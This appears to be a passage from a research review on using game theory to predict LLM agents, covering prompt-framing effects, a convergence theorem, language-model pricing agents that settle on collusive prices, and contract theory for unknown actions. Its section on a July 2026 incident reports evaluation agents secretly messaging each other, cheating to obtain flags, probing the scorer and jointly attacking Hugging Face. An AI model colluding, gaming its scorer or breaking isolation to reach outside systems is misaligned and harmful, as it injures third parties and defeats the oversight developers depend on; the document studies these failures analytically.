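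*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had already reported some of these problems in an earlier experiment with fewer scales. GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank. When the researchers divided the penalties by ten in a Vietnamese prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread them and tried to maximise its penalties. Han and colleagues' comparisons between languages also need caution, because their Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. That wording stayed the same at every scale, so it does not explain why rescaling the penalties changed behaviour within a language.

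### Renaming actions and changing the story

The names of the actions can also matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) repeated its experiments with the labels A and B swapped, and again with Z and Y. The models' beliefs about their opponents were about as accurate under each set of labels, but their choices favoured the letter A even when it came second. Adding the model's own beliefs about its opponent to the prompt removed much of this bias. The models had apparently worked out what the opponent would do, but did not fully use that information when choosing.

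This kind of bias could easily be mistaken for a social preference. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses four games in which the cooperative action is always labelled A and listed first. The paper acknowledges that it did not repeat the main experiment with the labels or the order reversed. If its models favour A, they will appear more cooperative than they are. In Han and colleagues' prompts, A is the label for defecting, so the same bias would make models appear more selfish.

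One of the first findings in this field was that the context in which a game is presented affects how language models play it. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) presented the same four games in several contexts, such as business, international relations and sharing with friends. Gharagozlou (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reanalysed part of this evidence, which covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, with 300 runs for each combination of model, game and context. The context of sharing with friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with business.

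Those models are old, but newer ones also respond to context. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with and without numerical payoffs. Adding the numbers made the models 7.7 points more likely to choose the Nash action and 10.6 points less likely to choose the action that was best for the group. When given only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, without a story, the vast majority of models defected. An analyst who tested a model only on payoff tables would therefore overestimate how often it defects when the same game is presented as a story.

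Moral prompts can have a similar effect in shared-resource games, where agents take from a common stock that they can exhaust. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in which language-model agents used a resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way, even though this did not change the payoffs.

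Researchers have begun to treat such checks as routine. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares plain, moral and risk-based descriptions of one prisoner's dilemma, and different ways of presenting the history of play. An analyst could test a proposed prompt in the same way and report the range of behaviour across versions of the game instead of a single rate.

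### Moving a payoff across a threshold

Experiments that change which action is best seem to be much rarer. In the Share and Guard game, the clearest test would be to raise x from just below 4 to just above it. An agent that cares only about the stated payoffs should then stop sharing, whatever it expects its partner to do. When x is between 0 and 4, the prediction also depends on the agent's expectations, so the researcher would have to ask the model how likely its partner is to share and compare the answer with x/4. A model may not behave this way. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) points out that global games and related theories are useful reference points but do not establish that language models form and use beliefs as the theories assume.

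Two games in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* would make a good test of whether a model follows the payoffs. In its prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Its version of snowdrift, a game with the same structure as chicken, swaps the 0 and the 1. Defecting is still the best response to a partner that cooperates, but cooperating becomes the best response to one that defects. A model that follows the payoffs should therefore behave differently in the two games only when it predicts that its partner will defect. A constant preference for the option labelled A would affect both games, so it would largely cancel out in the comparison.

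The evidence on payoff changes is weaker. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* found that GPT-4 defected less as cooperation became more rewarding, as a self-interested agent might. Affonso's set of games includes four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games, which have high, medium and low returns on contributions. A selfish agent should change its choice only if the return crosses the level at which it gets back as much as it contributes. The paper's main results do not show how contributions varied with the return, so we cannot tell from them whether recent reasoning models respond to this threshold.

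Tests of language models in a ten-round game show how often they cooperate in the last round, when the threat of retaliation disappears. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and about 57% of the time in the tenth. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.

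The stated payoffs correctly predict Gemini's last move but not Claude's. In the standard game, a model that cooperates with a cooperating partner in the last round gives up 2 points. If Claude understood the game and expected its partner to cooperate, it must have placed an unstated value of at least 2 points on cooperating. Affonso acknowledges that Claude may instead have failed to consider that the game was about to end. An analyst could not have predicted from a long record of cooperation in earlier rounds which model would defect at the end.

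### A theorem for agents that reason about each other

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks whether language-model agents must eventually reach an equilibrium if they learn about each other during play. ("Zero-shot" means that they receive no special training for the game.) The agents repeat a game indefinitely, see every past action and give later rounds less weight. Each agent keeps a list of strategies that the others might be following and updates the probability of each as it observes their actions. To choose its own plan, it does the following:

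1. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. It finds the plan that does best against that strategy.

Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response. The random draw reflects evidence that language models do not reliably maximise their expected payoff, and behave more as if they had sampled one possibility and reasoned from it. This costs the agent something, because it ignores the other possibilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the probabilities on the list are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected loss is at most

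1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which is the probability that two independent draws would differ. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most about 0.02.

Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. More exactly, for any margin epsilon there is almost surely a time after which the predicted course of play stays within epsilon of one produced by some epsilon-equilibrium. For agents that use posterior-sampling best response, the result requires four things:

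- Each agent's list includes the strategy that the others are really following.
- The evidence eventually reduces to zero the probability of every listed strategy that would call for a different response.
- The agents carry out the plans they select.
- The game is not one, such as matching pennies, in which every agent would do worse than it could otherwise ensure if the others could foresee its action.

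Kang treats a strategy as a complete rule for responding to any history, which can include a rule for learning. The agent therefore has a fixed target even though the others are also learning and their behaviour keeps changing. The guarantee applies only if the agent's list of strategies contains that target. This condition is demanding for language models, because most of the games in Han and colleagues' experiment matched none of four textbook strategies, so a short list of such strategies could easily leave out the right one.

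The theorem also does not predict which equilibrium the agents will reach, or how long they will take, even if all its assumptions hold. For example, in a repeated Share and Guard game with x = 3, sharing for ever and guarding for ever are both equilibria.

Kang extends the result to agents that do not know their own payoffs. After each round, an agent sees only its own payoff, with random noise. It knows how the noise is distributed and has a list of possible tables of average payoffs, one of which is correct. It now draws both a strategy for the others and a payoff table for itself, and finds the best plan for that pair. Its shortfall is at most 2α + 4δ, where α is the probability it gives to strategies that would lead it to evaluate its plans wrongly, and δ is the corresponding probability for payoff tables. With both at 5%, the bound is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both probabilities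 shrink to zero and the agents carry out their plans, the guarantee of eventual equilibrium still holds.

An agent does not have to learn the whole payoff table. Two tables that differ only on outcomes it never reaches may both remain on the list of candidates, as long as the difference would not change its plans. But the theorem assumes that the agent pursues the payoffs it is learning about. If training has also given it a preference for cooperating, an analyst who leaves out that preference will calculate the equilibria of the wrong game.

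### Five repeated games

Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. They played the prisoner's dilemma, battle of the sexes, in which the agents want to match but prefer different options, and three games with an economic theme. In one, firms choose between regular prices, promotions and a price war. In another, a helper decides whether to support a recipient who might not work. In the third, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it.

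Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and from round 200 on, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. There were 20 runs for each game and method, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200. In one method, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In another, it predicted its partner's next action and then responded. In posterior-sampling best response, the model named a strategy from a list, and the system simulated a set of plans against that strategy and chose the best one.

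Kang used two scores. The broader one counts a joint action as a success if it is an equilibrium of the single-round game or part of a specified cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The stricter one counts only the cooperative path described in the prompt, which each agent was told to expect from its partner. The table shows the range of average scores across the five games.

| Method | Any equilibrium, payoffs known | Named path, payoffs known | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Named path, payoffs unknown |
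|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct choice** | 100% in four games, 0% in the seller game | 0% | 69.1–100% | 0–10% |
| **Predict, then act** | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| **Posterior-sampling best response** | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 72.7–79.1% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the broader score counts both joint cooperation and joint defection, so two copies that always chose the same action would score 100% whatever the payoffs were. The same is true of battle of the sexes. A perfect score in these games therefore does not show that the agents responded to their payoffs. It also does not show how well they did, since each agent in Kang's prisoner's dilemma gets 3 from joint cooperation but 0 from joint defection.

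By the stricter score, agents that looked only one round ahead never followed the cooperative path when they knew the payoffs, while agents that simulated whole plans almost always followed it. The first result fits Kang's separate theorem that agents looking one round ahead can be expected to reach only equilibria of the single-round game. But the prompt had already described the path and encouraged the agents to expect it, so the experiment tests whether they can carry out a cooperative plan, not whether they would choose it unprompted. The agents' strategic play also depended heavily on the simulation step, so a developer who deploys the same model without that step should not expect the same results.

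When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, even the best method left the path in about a quarter of the late rounds. The perfect scores are twenty successes in twenty runs, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 86%. Kang describes a matching version of the game with a fixed end, which would have shown whether the agents cooperate because of future rounds, but the main tables give no results for it.

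### How much matrix games reveal

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that testing models on another prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to reveal much about deployed agents. Such games leave out most of what matters in a real negotiation, while more complex simulations make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also respond strongly to irrelevant wording, have probably encountered the classic games in training, and may behave differently when they detect a test. Tilli proposes studying specific properties instead, such as whether an agent keeps its commitments, how well it predicts others and how easily others can exploit it.

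She also warns that a model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing a goal, which would give false reassurance about more capable agents. This concern applies less to some newer models. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the last round looks strategic, and most models in *GT-HarmBench* choose the Nash action when they are given only the payoffs. But we would also expect both results from a model that was trained on the textbook answer, so they do not show that it would reason as well in an unfamiliar situation.

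The main argument for simple games is that they allow an exact test. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change behaviour at all, whereas nobody knows how often two agents should reach a deal in a realistic negotiation. If behaviour does change, a badly estimated payoff table can't be the reason, because the researcher wrote the table. Tilli accepts a similar use of simulations, to check whether agents with known properties produce the outcomes one would expect from those properties.

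Failures in these games are therefore more informative than successes. A model that cooperates in a matrix game may not cooperate when it negotiates a contract, for the reasons Tilli gives. If a model's choices change with the units, its stated payoffs are not enough to predict it, at least in prompts of that kind. That result may not carry over to other models or settings either. Three of the five models in Han and colleagues' experiment are their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and a model that handles a penalty of 0.02 badly may handle a price in dollars well. To predict a particular agent, an analyst could run the same checks on its actual instructions, by changing the units and the order of the options, and then changing one payoff enough to make a different action best.

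## Pricing agents, open environments and actions left out of the model

Many firms already let software set their prices. Pricing is a good test for game theory because profit is easy to measure, and in a simulated market the researcher knows exactly how much profit each combination of prices yields. Even in simulated markets, agents told only to maximise profit often charge more than the standard equilibrium price.

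### The price in a single round

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, study a market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs its seller 1 to make. Both sellers choose their prices at the same time, an arrangement that economists call Bertrand competition. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller's sales are

100a/(a + b + 1), where a = e^(4(2 − p)) and b = e^(4(2 − r)).

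The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. Profit is sales times p − 1.

| | Seller's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Seller charges 1.66, rival charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

For a single round, the Nash equilibrium prediction is that both sellers charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. Two independent sellers would also each earn more at 1.92 than at 1.47, but, as in a prisoner's dilemma, each could then raise its profit from 34 to 41 by undercutting the other.

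In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors simulated this market with Q-learning sellers whose only objective was profit. Fish and colleagues recount that these sellers settled on prices above the one-shot price when they had enough time to learn. Their strategies resembled a system of rewards and punishments, in which a seller answered a price cut with its own cuts, which shrank over several rounds.

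Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit the trained sellers. The result also depends on the design of the algorithm. John Asker and co-authors found in 2023 that programming Q-learning sellers with the information that customers buy less at higher prices can change the outcome substantially. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the stability of high prices also depends on when the sellers move and what they can observe.

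### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need a separate training period to set prices, so Fish and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4 as rival sellers. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each model received its unit cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own recent sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round. It did not receive the demand formula. The prompt did not suggest cooperating with the rival or reveal that the rival was also a program. The models could communicate only through their prices.

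The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies. The first, here called the profitability prompt, also told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. It also told the model to settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

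Both prompts led to prices above 1.47. With the undercutting prompt, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged 1.69, about halfway between the one-shot and monopoly prices. With the profitability prompt, prices were substantially higher and total profits were close to the monopoly level. When asked, models with the profitability prompt also answered that a lower price sells more, so the difference did not come from a gap in their knowledge.

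Fish and colleagues attribute part of the effect to concern about price wars. Models with the profitability prompt mentioned avoiding a price war more often in their notes. Such remarks made up only 221 of about 88,000 sentences, so the researchers tested whether they affected prices. They reset each run to an early round, replaced the model's notes with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose a price again. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both tests erased the model's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. These effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the one-shot and monopoly prices, but they come from one sentence in one round and could build up over a longer run.

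Newer models also charge high prices. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The mean price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72. Each seller earned an average of 27.2 per round. Each would have earned 32.5 if both had always charged 1.79, so prices must have varied between sellers, rounds or runs. In other work, they found high prices to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models. Their GPT-4 results also held when demand was random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers had different prompts.

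*Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language models acting as firms chose quantities instead of prices and divided the market without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which models colluded by sending each other messages.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that these markets are much simpler than real ones and that they studied only one time horizon. They also define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. High prices would meet that definition even if the sellers had failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Evidence from actual firms is harder to interpret. Jonathan Adams and co-authors (2026) found that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but firms with growing market power may also be more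 likely to adopt it.

### The right payoffs in the wrong game

The researchers programmed the payoffs in these experiments, so the payoffs weren't wrong. Even if they had been, a small error couldn't explain the high prices. By the 2-delta bound, charging 1.92 could be an equilibrium of a single round only if some profits were off by at least 3.6, more than a tenth of what each seller earns at that price.

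The one-shot prediction fails because it ignores later rounds. Suppose each seller charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, and then charges 1.47 for ever. Undercutting gains about 7 once and loses about 11 in every later round. If the game has no known end, undercutting is unprofitable for a seller that values each round's profit at 40% or more of the previous round's. High prices can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Charging 1.47 in every round can also be an equilibrium, and folk theorems show that patient sellers can sustain almost any profit in between. The analyst's payoff table is the same for both of Fish and colleagues' prompts, so the analyst can't use it to predict which prompt leads to higher prices.

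It is also unclear whether the models were in an equilibrium of the repeated game. Fish and colleagues estimated that, among sellers with the profitability prompt, when one cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. Since sellers also tended to stay near their own previous price, a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lead the other seller to cut its price by about 0.02. If large cuts had the same proportional effect, a seller that permanently dropped its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still earn about 39 per round, compared with 34 at the higher price. The models may therefore have avoided price cuts that would have earned them more. However, large cuts might provoke a much stronger response than this estimate implies.

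Some sellers with the profitability prompt charged more than the monopoly price. Threats could in theory sustain such prices, but both sellers would earn more by lowering them, so these prices look more like mistakes than successful collusion.

Fish and colleagues also tried to lower prices by adding a statement to the undercutting prompt that earlier profits are better than later ones. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The statement didn't specify how much better earlier profits are, and mild impatience would not rule out high prices in the repeated game. But the models' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars as they were without the statement. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the models consider it more, even though the statement was meant to reduce its importance. An analyst who modelled the statement only as a lower weight on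 future profits would have missed this side effect.

### The July 2026 incident

The pricing agents could only set prices and write notes. Agents that can run programs on real computers have many more options, and their developers may not know all of them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. If they had, an analyst could have treated each run as a separate problem with a single agent.

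METR, an outside evaluator, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided up the work, and some agents assigned tasks to others, though they sometimes got in each other's way.

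METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many agents had tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

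Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Many of these agents thought they would fail anyway and had little to lose, but one still had a very large budget left when others persuaded it to end its run. METR did not notice agents taking advantage of the others' work without contributing. A model in which agents cared only about their own scores would probably have predicted much less help.

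METR's account of motives is less certain than its counts. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The test conditions also differed from those in OpenAI's products, because OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that its normal system prompt and surrounding software could make such intrusions more than 100 times rarer.

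### Payoff errors and missing actions

An analyst could have got the agents' payoffs wrong in several ways, for instance by overlooking their mistaken belief about the scorer or their willingness to help each other. But even after correcting these errors, the analyst would not have predicted the attack using a model in which agents could not communicate or reach another company's computers.

For example, suppose x = 1 in the Share and Guard game and the analyst knows all the payoffs for Share and Guard exactly. The analyst doesn't know that each agent can also choose Take, which copies the other's data without permission. Take pays 5 if the other agent shares and 2 if it guards or takes. Against an agent that takes, Share pays 0 and Guard pays 1. Take is best whatever the other agent does, so both agents take and get 2. The analyst predicts some combination of Share and Guard, which is wrong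 even though the payoffs for those two actions were correct.

Allowing for larger payoff errors would add more combinations of Share and Guard to the list, but never Take, because the model leaves it out. The 2-delta bound applies only if the model and the true game have the same actions. If the analyst had included Take but given it too low a payoff, a large enough allowance would cover the error.

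An unknown channel between the agents makes predictions fail less completely. Suppose each agent breaks a certain rule in one run in 100. If the runs are independent, two agents both break it in only one pair of runs in 10,000. If both follow the same message, they could both break it in one pair in 100. An analyst who assumes independent choices can't account for this, but correlated equilibrium already allows for any common signal, so it can cover a channel that only carries messages.

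METR found that during the July incident, participation in the attack rose quickly from about 20% of the agents on the message board to over 90% after one of them reported an early success. Tests of isolated agents could not have measured this response to a message. But OpenAI also found that some agents read the messages and declined to take part.

OpenAI could have known about the channel before July. According to its technical report, its agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, using access they had for another purpose. One of its teams observed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't recognise its significance. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. An analyst who had seen the May messages could have added communication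 to the model, even without foreseeing the attack.

### Contracts for unknown actions

Economists have studied what a principal can guarantee without knowing everything an agent can do. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll considered a principal who pays an agent according to its output. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have others. The principal wants the contract that guarantees the highest payoff in the worst case. Carroll proved that a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the output, is optimal.

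Suppose the principal knows of one project, which produces 50 or 150 with equal probability and costs the agent 25 in effort. The agent gets half of the output.

1. The known project gives the agent an average of 50 in pay, or 25 after the cost of its effort.
2. The agent will choose an unknown action only if that action also gives it at least 25.
3. Since the agent's pay is half the output, any such action must produce at least 50 on average.
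4. The principal keeps the other half, which is at least 25.

If the agent's share is s, the same steps guarantee the principal (1 − s)(100 − 25/s), which is highest when s is one half.

A bonus can cost the principal the same on average as the linear contract but guarantee the principal less. Suppose the agent gets 100 if output reaches 150 and nothing otherwise. The known project still pays the agent an average of 50. But the agent might also have an effortless action that produces 150 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. That action also gives the agent 25, so the agent may choose it, leaving the principal with only 12.5. The linear contract avoids this because under it the agent can't do well unless the principal does too.

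As AISI points out, Carroll's result assumes that no action could severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent has an effortless action that produces 200 half the time and otherwise causes a loss of 1,000. If the agent gets half of any gain but bears none of the loss, this action earns it 50 on average, twice what it gets from the known project. The principal loses 450 on average. Step 3 fails because the agent's pay no longer depends on the full result. The agent would make the same choice if the possible loss were a million, so no positive share of the gains limits the harm.

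Making the agent bear half of the losses would restore the guarantee, but an AI agent may have nothing to pay with. It may also pursue something other than the reward its developer gives it, in which case a better contract would not control its choices. AISI does not want to assume that severely harmful actions are impossible when the agent is an AI. One open problem it lists is how a principal should weigh a lower probability of harm against a less useful model.

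The agents in the July incident had this kind of incentive, because their scores did not fall when they harmed an outside company. OpenAI relied on isolation to prevent such harm. Isolation can make Carroll's assumption reasonable by limiting the damage an unknown action can do. But the guarantee then depends on the isolation holding against actions the developer hasn't thought of.
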